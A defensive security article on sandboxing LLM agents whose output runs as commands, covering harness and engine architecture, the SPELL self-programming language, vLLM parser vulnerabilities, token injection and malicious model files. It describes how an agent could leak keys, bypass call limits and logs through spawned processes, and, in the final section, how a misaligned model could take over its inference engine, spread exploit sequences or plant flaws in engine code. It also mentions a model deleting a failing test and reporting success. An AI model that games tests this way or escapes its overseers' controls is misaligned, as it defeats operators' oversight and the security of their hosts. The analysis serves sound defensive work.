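# Sandboxing and privilege limits for language models whose output runs as commands

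## What does it mean for a model's output to run as commands?

A large language model is a program that generates text. The text has an effect only when another program reads it and carries it out, which is how coding agents edit files and run commands for a developer. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Sandboxing and privilege limits restrict what that other program can do with the text.

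A model depends on other programs to run commands. An inference engine loads the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) onto processors, generates tokens and turns them into a response. A harness builds the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls (structured requests in the output, for instance to run a shell command) and starts the next turn. These programs, together with the interpreters and machines they run on, make up the runtime. Engineers can change much of the runtime without changing the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter which tools are available and when the agent stops. An update can also alter permissions, so a model that is harmless in one harness can be able to wipe a database in another.

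### From a token to a command

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the model's first tool call is a command that runs the test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a call. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's message, and sends it to the inference engine over HTTP. One of the tools is a shell, whose description lists the fields of a call: the command, the working directory and a time limit.

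The open-source engine vLLM divides its work among several processes. According to its *Architecture Overview*, an API server receives the request and converts the text into tokens, an engine core schedules the job, and one worker process per GPU loads the weights and does the computing. A machine with four GPUs typically runs six of these processes. The workers have access to the weights and GPU memory, but they handle the model's output only as integers, and nothing at this stage interprets it. According to Ubicloud, a cloud provider, vLLM then converts the integers back into text on the server side, not in the engine core.

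Next, the output parser has to split the text into an answer, the model's reasoning and its tool calls, which is harder because model families mark these in different ways. Some write a call as JSON (a common notation for structured data), some wrap it in tags, and some write it like a line of Python. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists more than twenty parsers for this reason, and vLLM lets operators add their own. The engine can force a call's arguments to match the format that the tool declares. When the model may choose whether to call a tool, the engine does this only if the developer sets a strict option. Otherwise, the parser extracts calls from whatever text the model generated, and the arguments may be malformed. Forcing the format doesn't restrict what a command does, so a command that deletes the failing test fits the shell tool's format as well as one that runs it.

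The parser is the first program on this path to interpret the output, and it often runs close to the weights. vLLM's parsers are Python code in the serving software, so they ordinarily have all the rights of the account that started the server. The parser can also run elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes a choice between a parser in Dynamo, the company's serving system, and the one in the engine. A correct parser only returns data, but one of vLLM's used to execute arguments as code.

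The harness receives the call as a tool name and arguments. Li (2026), in *From Prompt to Harness*, follows a request through a small harness named Coderlet. Coderlet waits for the complete response, checks the name and the shape of the arguments in every call, and runs the valid calls in the order the model generated them. If a call is invalid, Coderlet sends the model a rejection notice and leaves the files untouched. Li states that security isolation needs separate mechanisms beyond this checking. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), this is also the point at which to decide what permissions each tool has, where it runs, and which risky actions need a person's approval. A harness on a developer's machine usually runs under the developer's account, so it can read the developer's files. It also holds the credential for the inference service.

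To run the test, the harness starts a shell or an interpreter and gives it the command. On ordinary operating systems, a new process inherits the account of the process that started it, so without further measures the command can do whatever the developer could do from the keyboard, including reading private keys and deleting the project. The shell and the programs it starts send their requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, through system calls. Unix kernels distinguish mainly between the superuser and everyone else (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, 2003). The kernel's decision to allow a request does not depend on whether a person typed the command or a model generated it.

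The harness then appends the test's output to the prompt, tied to the call that produced it, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model generates an ordinary message instead of a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same basic loop for Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and a third agent, OpenClaw. In these systems, the harness fixes the orchestration policy, the rule that decides what happens between one model turn and the next. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) instead makes the model's output itself the program that decides.

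Because of this loop, the model reads each command's output, which can include text from files that strangers wrote, before it generates the next command. A command's effects also outlast the conversation. In Li's account, a file that a tool has changed may stay changed even if the harness later fails to record the change.

### One machine or two

When Codex uses OpenAI's service, the developer's laptop runs the harness and the shell, while OpenAI's servers hold the weights. The parser interprets the model's output on the engine's host (a host is the machine on which an engine or a sandbox runs), and the shell interprets it on the laptop. A sandbox around the shell therefore does not protect the parser.

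Some tools also run on the provider's servers. Anthropic distinguishes tools that the customer's application executes from tools that Anthropic executes itself, such as web search and code execution. The model usually receives the results of Anthropic's tools before the customer receives a response. The provider is responsible for containing commands that run on its servers.

With local inference, the model and the program that runs its output can be on the same machine. Codex can send its requests to any endpoint that implements the right interface, including a local one. In vLLM's introductory example, a Python program connects to an engine on the same computer, then runs the function named in the model's output. An application can also load vLLM as a library, without a server, so that the weights sit inside the application's runtime.

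A command that runs on such a machine under the engine's account can read the weight files, stop the engine or edit its code. It may also be able to reach the engine's internal connections. An older edition of vLLM's *Security* documentation warned that PyTorch, the machine-learning library vLLM uses, omits authorisation from its distributed communication for speed, and may accept these connections on every network interface even when vLLM runs on a single host. The page recommended a firewall and an isolated network. These keep other machines out, but a firewall at the machine's edge does not separate two processes inside it. Anyone who gives a local model a shell needs to separate its commands from the engine by running them under a different account, without access to the weights or the engine's code, and in a sandbox whose network excludes the engine's internal ports.

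### The limits, applied to a failing test

Provos and colleagues define a privilege as a security attribute that certain operations require. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have no more privileges than its job requires. To fix a test, the agent must read and write the project folder, run the test program and perhaps download a package, but it does not need access to the developer's mail or the right to publish a release.

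A sandbox enforces that principle on the code inside it. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software from any system resource it is not authorised to use. Here the sandbox would hold a copy of the project, let the test run, cap its time and memory, and block everything else. Sandboxes range from containers, which are groups of processes that share the host's kernel, to microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernel.

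A sandbox may not cover every tool a model can use. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools the user adds from other servers have to enforce their own limits. Codex also adds a message to the prompt that describes the sandbox's file and network permissions. The message may help the model avoid some commands that would be blocked, but the limits have to be enforced by software that the model's output cannot override.

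An escape occurs when code in a sandbox gains access that the sandbox should deny, such as when a command from the agent reads a private key in the developer's home directory, outside the project copy. If the agent deletes the failing test and reports success, that is not an escape, because the sandbox permits writing to the project copy, and only a review of the change will catch it.

A trust boundary separates parts of a system that have different privileges, so data crossing it needs checking. One such boundary lies between the sandbox and the harness, and another between the generated text and the parser that reads it. Privilege separation splits a system along such boundaries so that each part has only the rights it needs. The classic case is OpenSSH, a program for remote login. Its server used to handle each network connection with superuser rights, so one programming error could give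 an attacker control of the whole machine. Provos and colleagues moved the network traffic into a child process without privileges and left a small privileged process, the monitor, to validate and perform a short list of operations for it. The child never receives the server's private key and can only request a signature. If it requests something that the list does not allow at that point, the monitor terminates. The redesign would have limited the damage from bugs in earlier versions that had led to system compromise, including some discovered only after it was built.

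Lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, advise assuming that an attacker already controls the child process. The same assumption is sensible for an agent's sandbox. The agent's commands run in the sandbox without credentials, while the harness outside holds the token that can submit a change to the shared repository and inspects the change before using the token. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service that roughly follows this pattern, where the harness runs separately from the sandbox and the sandbox cannot reach the credentials. As in OpenSSH, an attacker who controls the unprivileged side can still send requests to the privileged side.

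### Three reasons to distrust the output

In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic names four causes of dangerous actions by agents: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. The first two are both errors, which leaves three reasons to distrust an agent.

A model may mistakenly generate a command that clears a shared database as if it were a test database. Disposable copies, limits on files and resources, and human approval for irreversible actions address such errors because they limit the damage, and a mistaken command is not a deliberate attempt to get around them.

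In prompt injection, a model reads text containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. A comment in a source file or an error message from a third-party package could carry such instructions into the test-fixing session. Limits on credentials and on egress (network traffic that leaves the sandbox) leave an attacker little to steal and few ways to send it out. Dividing privileges to keep untrusted text away from the choice of commands addresses injection at an earlier stage.

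A model may pursue an aim its operators did not set. For example, its output might loosen the harness's approval settings while appearing only to repair the test. The defense is to isolate the engine, the harness and the shell well enough to withstand deliberate attack, because such a model may probe for flaws over many turns without outside help.

According to Anthropic's post, the defence is to block the action whatever produced it. This is right about the mechanism, since a kernel that refuses to open a file does so whatever the reason for the request. But some outputs will test the limits harder than others. A container that is enough to guard against a mistaken deletion may not stop a model that searches for flaws in the kernel the container shares with the host.

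### What the output might reach

Four targets lie within possible reach of a model's output:

- **The inference engine**, which handles the weights and other users' requests. Output reaches it through the parser on every response, and through commands as well if they run on the same machine.
- **The harness**, with its settings, its record of the conversation and its credentials. Control of it means control over which later commands need approval.
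- **The sandbox's host**, meaning the kernel, the files and the other processes on the machine where the commands run.
- **Outside systems**, such as code repositories, databases and websites. Commands can reach these without any escape if the sandbox allows the network connection and the agent holds a working credential.

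## What can a model do when it writes the program that runs it?

In the agents described so far, the model picks commands and the harness decides what follows each one. Some newer designs let the model decide that too. This removes the place where operators usually put turn limits, approvals and logs, though it does not by itself give the model more access to files or machines.

### Three ways to arrange the turns

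The usual loop, described in the previous section, is called ReAct. When an agent repairs a failing test this way, the harness determines how much of the test's output and the earlier conversation goes into the next prompt.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps the loop but puts an interpreter inside it, to handle prompts too long for a model to read at once. The harness starts a Python interpreter, stores the user's prompt there as a variable and adds a function that calls a model. The main model first sees only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and passes pieces to further model calls. The interpreter keeps its variables between turns. After each turn, the harness adds the code and a brief summary of its printed output to the history, then calls the main model again,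 until the code sets a variable named Final. On a test where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries in a long text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58 with this arrangement.

Model-written code can make thousands of model calls within a single turn by looping over the pieces of a long prompt. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the main model can take at most *K*/*c* turns if each turn adds *c* tokens to a context window of *K* tokens, but each turn can still launch any number of further calls. The experiments also cap recursion at between zero and three levels. The called models only return text when the cap is one, but can get their own interpreters when it is higher.

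Self-programmed execution (SPE) removes the outer loop. O'Connor defines it in one line:

`self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))`

The prefix is the beginning of a program. The model completes the program, and the harness only executes it. The run ends unless the program makes a self-call with a new prefix. In the test-fixing session, the model could write a program that runs the test and, if it fails, starts another turn with only the last twenty lines of output. It could also write one that gets a patch from each of three copies of the model and compares the patches.

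### What the theorem proves

O'Connor describes all these systems as agentic machines, each of which is a triple (*S*, *p*, *h*). *S* is the set of states the system can be in, and *p* gives the prompt that the model receives in each state. The harness function *h* takes a state and the model's completion and returns the next state, a halt, or a symbol for a computation that runs forever without reaching another model call. The orchestration policy at a state *x* is the function that maps each completion *c* to *h*(*x*, *c*).

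A two-state machine shows how such a policy can restrict a model. Suppose states, prompts and completions are all either 0 or 1, and the prompt is the current state. If the harness multiplies the state by the completion to get the next state, a model in state 1 can choose either state next, but in state 0 every completion leads back to 0. If the harness ignores the completion, the model cannot affect the next state.

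O'Connor uses embeddings to compare machines of different sizes. An embedding of a machine *X*′ in a machine *X* is a copy of *X*′ inside *X*. Formally, it is a map *e* that sends different states of *X*′ to different states of *X* and preserves prompts and transitions.

A copied state gives the model the same prompt as the original state, so *p*(*e*(*x*′)) = *p*′(*x*′). For any completion *c* the model returns, the state that follows the copied one is a copy of the state that follows the original, so *h*(*e*(*x*′), *c*) = *e*(*h*′(*x*′, *c*)).

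The model receives only prompts, so it cannot distinguish the copy from the original. A state is an SPE state if the machine contains a copy of itself and the model can move from that state to any state of the copy with a single completion. In the multiplying machine, state 1 is an SPE state and state 0 is not.

Theorem 2.5 applies to a machine whose states are programs paused at a model call. On this machine, the program "query the model, then evaluate whatever it returns" is an SPE state, because the model can write out the program for any state, and evaluating that text produces the state. By Corollary 2.6, the model can also start from this program and install any computable agentic machine that uses the same prompts and completions, including an ordinary ReAct loop. Conversely, an operator could fix in advance any orchestration program that a model might write. O'Connor distinguishes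 SPE by who specifies the policy.

Neither result gives the model power over the evaluator. The completion is an input to *h*, and no completion can change *h*. If the model installs another machine, *h* evaluates that machine's rules as program text. The language in the proof can define functions, quote and evaluate programs, and call a model, but it has no operation that opens a file or starts a process, so a model could reach every state of the installed machine without reading a file.

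The proof also treats *h* as a mathematical function, which cannot have bugs. A real evaluator is software on a host, and some account can edit its files. The theorem doesn't cover the quality of that software or the permissions of the account that runs it, which determine whether a model's output can alter the evaluator.

### How SPELL works

O'Connor also built a working language for SPE, called SPELL. It is a dialect of Lisp, a family of languages in which programs have the same form as the data they handle, so a program can easily edit its own source. SPELL needs this because the same text is both the model's prompt and the program that produces the next prompt. A first turn might look like this:

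```
(quine completion
  (eval (do
    (quine prompt "Fix the failing test.")
    '(!call-now result (io/sh "make test")))))
```

A quine is a program that reproduces its own source. The outer `quine` form binds the name `completion` to the text of the whole program, so the program can copy or change itself. The `do` block runs its expressions in order and returns the last one. The apostrophe turns that last expression into data, so it does not run until `eval` receives it. Then `!call-now` runs the test, adds the output to the source as a new definition and calls the model with the longer program.

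The second turn's program contains the first turn's program. If SPELL simply evaluated everything from the top, it would rerun the test and call the model again, in an endless loop. The default evaluator therefore lacks effect functions, which act outside the program by writing a file, running a command or calling a model. Only `eval` makes them available, and a program that calls one in the default evaluator gets an error. Once the model has added a new expression at the end, the old one is no longer last and has no further effect. Each self-call also starts in a fresh environment, so a new program cannot overwrite its caller's variables.

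SPELL groups its effect functions into namespaces, which an operator grants in an agent's configuration file. Three of them cover files and commands:

- **io-read** reads and searches files, lists directories, runs a few read-only commands of the version-control program git, and returns environment variables.
- **io-write** creates, edits, copies, moves and deletes files.
- **io-exec** runs shell commands and other programs, and watches directories for changes.

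Existing models can use the language without special training. On Terminal-Bench 1.1, a set of 80 command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort solved 40 tasks with SPELL for $40.72 and 43 with Codex CLI for $83.86. But an agent can be cheap without SPE. At medium effort, mini-swe-agent, a simple harness with a fixed loop and one shell tool, solved 44 tasks for $30.71, while SPELL solved 36 for $25.72. On AppWorld, a test of computer use, SPELL solved 24 of 57 tasks, while Codex CLI solved 36 at a third of the cost.

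The SPELL agent had all the file and shell functions, and Codex ran in its full-access mode, so these runs don't show how well the namespaces contain a model.

The models also made little use of their freedom. GPT-5.4 mostly called itself once per turn, as an ordinary loop would, and in 1,125 recorded runs it tried only once to contact another agent, and failed. This may reflect habit more than ability. When O'Connor set games that required several agents to work in parallel, GPT-5.4 coordinated them validly in 9 of 24 trials, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 22.

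### Is the trailing-expression rule a security limit?

The rule controls when and how often an effect happens. It protects against accidents by stopping an old command from running again just because its text is still in the program, and by making an effect function fail if the model puts it in the wrong place.

The rule does very little to stop a harmful command, because the model also writes the trailing expression. That expression can contain any effect function the agent holds, inside loops and conditions, so an operator who approves or counts trailing expressions isn't approving or counting individual actions. In one of O'Connor's games, GPT-5.4 had to pass a sentence through eight fresh model calls, each of which reworded it, and one successful program did this from a single trailing expression. In the ordinary coding runs, most turns contained at least two file or shell calls, and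 one contained fourteen.

It is also unclear how strictly SPELL confines side effects to the end of the program. O'Connor writes that a main program can call `eval` to run an inner program with side effects, as the standard wrapper does, but the guide given to models lists `eval` among the functions reserved for the trailing expression. The difference matters little for security, because each agent's `eval` provides only the namespaces configured for that agent. An agent without io-exec has no shell function available anywhere in its program. O'Connor therefore calls the namespaces SPELL's primary capability boundary.

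SPELL creates a trust boundary that an ordinary loop lacks, because the results of commands become part of a program's source. The runtime inserts a test's output as a quoted string. If the quoting failed, text from a file could become an expression that the next evaluation runs. The defence is to convert every result with one well-tested function and never to parse untrusted text as code. SPELL's guide warns models about parsing untrusted text. Correct quoting does not stop prompt injection, since the model still reads the string, although a recursive call without effect functions could read it instead.

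### What an agent can do with io-read

Suppose an operator wants an agent to diagnose a failing test without changing anything, and grants it only io-read. The agent cannot run the test, because its `eval` does not provide the shell function and any call to it fails. SPELL tries to repair unknown function names by searching the available namespaces, but this cannot supply a function that the operator has left out. The agent has to work out the fault by reading the source code and the test.

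It can also read environment variables, the named values that a process receives from whatever started it. Developers often keep passwords and access keys there. lukejoconnor's *Spell*, the language's public code repository, tells users to supply their Anthropic, OpenAI or Fireworks keys this way. If the process that runs the evaluator holds such a key, an agent with "read-only" access can copy it into its program. The key then goes into the next prompt, any log of the prompts and perhaps the final answer. This agent has no network function, so it can't use the key itself, but anyone who can read those texts could.

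Moving the key into a file would not protect it. SPELL's default provider takes its login from a file in the user's home directory, and the guide to io-read mentions no restriction on which paths an agent may read. It would be better to start the evaluator without secrets in its environment, under an account that can read only the project, and have a separate process hold the key and make the model calls. An operator could also remove the environment function from io-read, but the agent could still read any file the account can.

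The name io-exec is also misleading, because a shell command can read and write files. An agent with io-exec alone can therefore do most of what the other two namespaces allow. Only the operating system can limit what the command does once it has started. Operators also have to choose the narrow namespaces deliberately, because the default command-line agent that lukejoconnor describes has file, shell and web functions and can start other agents.

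### Can a spawned agent have more rights than its parent?

O'Connor's appendix on capability boundaries does not directly say whether a subagent can have namespaces its parent lacks, but the surrounding documentation implies that it can. By default, a new agent uses the configuration of the agent that spawned it, so both have the same namespaces. An operator can also define named subagents, each with its own configuration file. These inherit their parent's provider and model unless the file specifies others. O'Connor does not include namespaces among the inherited settings, and describes no check that a subagent's namespaces are a subset of its parent's.

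A read-only agent could therefore have commands run for it if one of its subagents holds io-exec, or if it can send messages to an agent already running with wider rights. Privilege separation in OpenSSH also relies on such requests, so allowing them need not be a mistake. But OpenSSH's monitor checks each request against a short list, whereas a subagent is a language model that reads a request in prose and may carry it out.

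An operator who wants an agent to stay read-only should give it an empty list of subagents and withhold the namespace for spawning and messaging agents. If the operator instead omits the list and the configuration doesn't inherit one, SPELL looks for subagents automatically.

### Moving the controls out of the loop

In a ReAct loop, control returns to the harness between every two turns, which is a convenient time to count turns, ask a person for approval and record what happened. With a recursive language model, the harness still regains control between the main model's turns, but the code can make many calls in between. SPE has no fixed loop, so the controls have to move into the effect functions, since a program that stays within the language must call one of them to act on anything outside itself.

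The function that calls the model should enforce turn limits, counting calls and spending for the whole run, including those of spawned agents. A limit on recursion depth is not enough, because a loop can make any number of calls at the same depth. SPELL has settings to limit depth and total spending, and setting either to zero removes that limit. Neither setting stops a program that computes forever without calling a model, so the operating system also needs to enforce a time limit.

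O'Connor's tests show why several limits are useful. In the games with parallel agents, a planned 900-second limit did not work for the first twelve GPT-5.6 Sol trials. One of them ran for 2,226 seconds and reached the recursion limit.

Approval checks belong in the functions that change files, run commands or contact other systems. A person who reads the program beforehand may not be able to tell what it will do, because the code can build a command as it runs or choose between commands based on an earlier result. The function receives the actual command and can show it to a person for approval before running it. It can do the same for calls from spawned agents, which a check on the main agent's turns would miss.

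When a message arrives from another agent, SPELL's runtime sets aside the recipient's trailing expression and gives the model another turn. An operator could adapt this mechanism to interrupt a run, but would still need a way to approve individual calls, because one trailing expression can contain many calls.

Operators also keep control of the first program. They can write one that makes a self-call and, once that call returns, runs the tests or starts a review agent. The model's program runs in its own environment, so it cannot remove this later step from within the language. The tests or review start only after the model's program has had its effects, so they can check a patch before it is published but are too late to prevent a deletion.

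Logging also has to move out of the conversation history. In a ReAct loop, that history serves as a rough record of the run, but a SPELL program can delete parts of its own history. One convenience function, `!peek`, drops a command's result after a single turn to save space, and GPT-5.4 used it heavily. O'Connor acknowledges that users consequently have less direct control over the context that shapes later actions. The model-call function should therefore record every prompt as it sends it, and the other effect functions should record their arguments and results, all in a place that the agent's own file functions cannot reach. SPELL can save traces and logs, but only if the user turns this on.

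Standing instructions need similar care. SPELL's model-call function adds the system prompt on every turn, so a program cannot delete it. But the user's task is part of the program, so the model can delete it, along with any safety rules it contains.

All these controls assume that the program cannot bypass the effect functions. A flaw in the language might let it do so by giving it access to the evaluator's own code. Restricted versions of Python and WebAssembly address this problem in different ways. SPELL removes direct access to the Java system it runs on, but O'Connor reports no attempt to break that barrier.

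With io-exec, a shell command can start a new process. If that process has access to a key and a network connection, it can call a model and bypass SPELL's call count, approvals and log without exploiting any flaw. Anyone who grants io-exec should run the commands in a sandbox that contains no model credentials and cannot connect to the model service.

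## Can a model's output take over its inference engine?

The output parser processes a model's text before the harness does, so a fault in the parser can cause harm that approval steps and command sandboxes cannot prevent. For about a month in 2025, one of vLLM's parsers could execute part of a tool call as Python code on the inference server, which also held the model's weights. No attack is known to have used this fault, and no model is known to have broken into its own inference engine.

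### Why output parsers are easy to get wrong

vLLM supports more than 200 model architectures, and its examples include about 35 chat templates, small programs that lay out a conversation in the form a particular model expects. Each new format for reasoning and tool calls needs parsing code that somebody has to write and maintain. The developers are also under pressure to make the engine as fast as possible, and few people think of a parser as a way into the server.

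The markers are ambiguous because a model can write about a marker as well as use it. When a vLLM user discussed reasoning with MiniMax-M3, the model's answer mentioned the marker that opens a reasoning block, and vLLM treated the mention as the start of one. That error did little harm, but a similar one in code that executes commands would be much worse.

Parsers also change constantly. In *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, users discuss a 2026 patch for vLLM's Qwen3 reasoning parser. The patch's title lists problems with raw text tags, end detection and token counting. One user rebuilt the server with the patch and found in a short test that tool calls improved. People who patch a parser this way may be running code that few people have reviewed.

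The parser must also convert each argument in a tool call to the type the tool expects. Qwen3 Coder, a model for programming, marks its calls with XML-style tags, so every argument reaches the parser as text. The parser has to turn "12" into a number if the tool expects a number, and leave it as text if the tool expects a string. It can usually get the type from the tool's declaration. When the declaration did not determine the type, vLLM's parser used Python's `eval()` to convert the argument.

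### The Qwen3 Coder flaw

Python's `eval()` function evaluates the expression in a string. This makes it a convenient way to convert text into values, such as turning the text of a list into a list. But an expression can also call functions that open files or start programs, and these run with all the rights of the process that called `eval()`. `ast.literal_eval()` is a safer way to convert text because it accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists.

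The flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-9141. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions for reaching it:

- The operator had enabled automatic tool calling.
- The operator had selected the `qwen3_coder` parser.
- The tool's declaration gave the argument no type, or one that the parser did not recognise.

The flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and vLLM's developers fixed it in 0.10.1.1. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, a page that the security company labels as AI-generated, the parser was merged in July 2025 and the flaw was disclosed and patched on 20 August. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) followed a day later and advised operators to upgrade. Operators who could not upgrade could avoid the flaw by not using the first two settings together.

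Google's Gemini reviewed the code before the merge and correctly flagged the `eval()` call as a critical vulnerability, but vLLM's lead maintainer merged the code anyway. A better detection tool would not have helped unless somebody acted on its findings.

According to Wiz, an attacker could use this flaw to read data including model weights, access keys and environment variables, and to change how the hosted model behaves. vLLM separates its API server from its GPU workers, but this gives little protection if they all run under one account, since that account can open the weight files. Whether the attacker could control the whole host would depend on what else the account is allowed to do and whether the operator had put the engine in a container.

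### Who was the attacker supposed to be?

According to OSV's advisory, "any authenticated user" could exploit the flaw if they could "get the model to pass the code as an argument to a tool call." This account assumes that a person attacks the server and the model only relays the attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* makes the same assumption. Red Hat, whose own products never contained the flaw, rated it Important rather than Critical because an attacker would need valid login credentials.

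That reasoning does not cover prompt injection or a model that acts on an aim of its own. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or code repository does not need an account on the inference server, because a legitimate user's agent will read the text and send it there. A model does not need to log in either, because the engine is already running it.

The severity score depends on this choice of attacker. The 8.8 comes from CVSS, a standard formula whose inputs include how much access an attacker needs beforehand. If the attacker needs no privileges and everything else stays the same, the score is 9.8, which counts as Critical. One could argue that an attack through a model is also harder to carry out, because the model has to produce the right text. Changing the attack's complexity from low to high as well lowers the score to 8.1.

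A model acting alone would also have had less control than a hostile user. The operator sets the first two conditions when starting the server, and the third depends on the tool declarations sent with a request. A model could not have changed any of these through its output, so it could have used the flaw only if the server already had the right settings and a developer had declared one of the model's tools carelessly.

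### Output that stalls the engine

Two other published flaws in vLLM's tool parsers could stop a server from working but not run code on it. Both involve regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Some patterns can match the same characters in several ways, and Python's regular expression engine may try every combination before reporting that there is no match. If each of *n* characters allows two choices, the engine may make 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, which is more than a billion for thirty characters.

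According to OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), the parser for tool calls that look like Python code had a pattern of this kind from version 0.6.4 until the fix in 0.9.0. Its severity is 6.5 because it threatens only the service's availability. Red Hat (2026) recorded similar flaws in versions from 0.6.3 up to 0.9.0, including one in the parser for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. A model could conceivably trigger such a flaw by accident, since one unlucky string in a tool call is enough.

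More recent vulnerability reports mostly concern what clients send to an engine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026), an August notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes another slow regular expression in vLLM, this time in the code that forces output into a set format. The request supplies the pattern, so the model cannot influence it. Version 0.26.0 fixes the problem.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, reported six flaws in SGLang in July 2026. One let an unauthenticated client run commands through the endpoint that loads adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a memory error triggered by a negative number in a request to llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers. NVD's *CVE-2026-43632 Detail* covers another llama.cpp memory error, in which the server can free its vocabulary data while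 a request is still using it.

A brief search of public records found no flaws that model output could trigger in the inference engines SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because public records omit flaws that nobody has noticed and flaws that developers fixed without publishing an advisory.

### Special tokens in the input

A second kind of attack begins with a model's input text. Every model has special tokens, vocabulary entries that mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn or the position of an image. If a user types the characters that spell such a token, the engine may convert them into the token itself and treat the user's text as a structural marker.

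In *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues used this confusion to crash three engines. Each prompt contained a placeholder for an image or video but included no actual media. vLLM counted the placeholders, tried to look up the dimensions of the missing media, and failed after one request. In TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine, the first request corrupted the engine's internal state and the second crashed a GPU worker. Ollama tried to use memory outside the permitted range and crashed.

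vLLM's version of the problem is now CVE-2026-44222. Rapid7, a security company, describes how a missing image or video leads to an error that the software does not handle, which ends the worker process or degrades the service. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) gives it a severity of 6.5 and counts every version from 0.6.1 up to 0.20.0 as affected. Ding and colleagues had already listed vLLM's response to their August 2025 report as "Fixed", so operators should go by the version number.

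Among other developers, Ding and colleagues list fixes from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft for their hosted services, but no response from SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama or Hugging Face's engine. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, did not consider the problem a vulnerability. Hugging Face's software has an option that stops user text from turning into special tokens, but Ding and colleagues say that almost no open models use it and that inference frameworks fail to start with it on.

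So far, the known result of token injection is a crash. Ding and colleagues also built an automated tester to look for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, and it found none. But they tested without access to the services' code, and they say the question needs deeper research.

Token injection is an attack by whoever writes the prompt, but in an agent loop the prompt also contains the model's earlier output and any files the agent has written and reread. If the engine does not neutralise special tokens in that text, a model's output could in principle trigger a flaw in the engine's input handling on the next turn. Filtering therefore has to cover the whole conversation, including the model's own turns.

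### Malicious model files

A third kind of attack uses a malicious model file and starts before the model generates anything. In *LIMA*, a paper for the 2026 WOOT security workshop, Sen, Longoria and Liu collected 60 published vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI. Malicious model files account for 25 of them, or 42 per cent.

A model file begins with a description of its contents, including the number of entries and the length of each. An engine that uses these figures without checking them may set aside too little memory and then write past the end of that memory. In llama.cpp, written in C and C++, this can let an attacker run code. A similar mistake in Ollama, written in Go, usually crashes the server, because Go checks array bounds as the program runs.

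Some model files also contain something that the engine executes by design, such as a chat template. CERT/CC describes one such flaw in SGLang, CVE-2026-5760. SGLang rendered these templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run Python code on the server when a request reached the endpoint that ranks documents. Rendering templates in a restricted environment prevents this attack.

These attacks come from whoever prepared the model file, and the weights inside could belong to a well-behaved model. Model files account for 12 of llama.cpp's 15 vulnerabilities in the collection but only 2 of vLLM's 25, so the danger varies greatly between engines.

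Sen and colleagues also wrote a scanner that found seven new vulnerabilities, three in LocalAI and two each in llama.cpp and Ollama. One of the LocalAI flaws let an attacker run commands. The scanner also detected 13 known flaws, which Sen and colleagues describe as still unpatched in recent releases. Nine of those were in vLLM, but the team tested version 0.8.3, which predates the 0.9.0 release that fixed the slow regular expressions. The result is therefore little evidence about vLLM in 2026.

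The collection is also a poor guide to how often a model's output can harm its inference engine. It includes two slow regular expressions in tool parsers, but none of its 21 subclasses covers parsers that run that output as code, so it appears to omit CVE-2025-9141.

### The case that a model could do it deliberately

An inference host is a valuable target for a model with aims that its operators did not set. It has enough computing power to run the model, it holds the weights, and it often has more access to the rest of a data centre than an ordinary computer on the internet has. To take over such a host through its own output, a model would have to get through four steps:

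1. The engine contains a flaw that some sequence of generated tokens can trigger.
2. The model finds the flaw, for instance while working on the engine's source code for a developer.
3. The model generates the sequence, which may look nothing like ordinary text and need not mean anything.
4. The flaw lets the model run code on the host, and not merely crash the engine.

CVE-2025-9141 met the first and last of these requirements. Gemini recognised that flaw from the source code in 2025, which is some evidence that the second can be met too. But calling `eval()` on untrusted text is a well-known mistake, and a subtle memory error would be much harder to find. Finding a flaw is probably harder than generating the tokens to exploit it, since a capable model that knows what text it needs can usually write it.

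The model must also be running on a vulnerable version of the engine it studied. A company that serves its own models may use private software that its models never see. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are more exposed because people often run them on new releases of public engines. Even people who take the threat seriously are unsure how likely the whole sequence is.

Once one model has found a sequence that takes over its inference engine, the takeover might be easy to repeat. The model could leave the sequence, or instructions for producing it, in files, file names or web addresses that other models will read later. If the flaw is in an output parser, a second model would still have to reproduce the sequence in its own output, but if the flaw is in the handling of special tokens, reading the sequence could be enough.

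A model that helps write an inference engine could add a flaw instead of looking for one. Parts written in C++ or CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, would suit this because a small memory error there can give an attacker control and is hard for a reviewer to spot.

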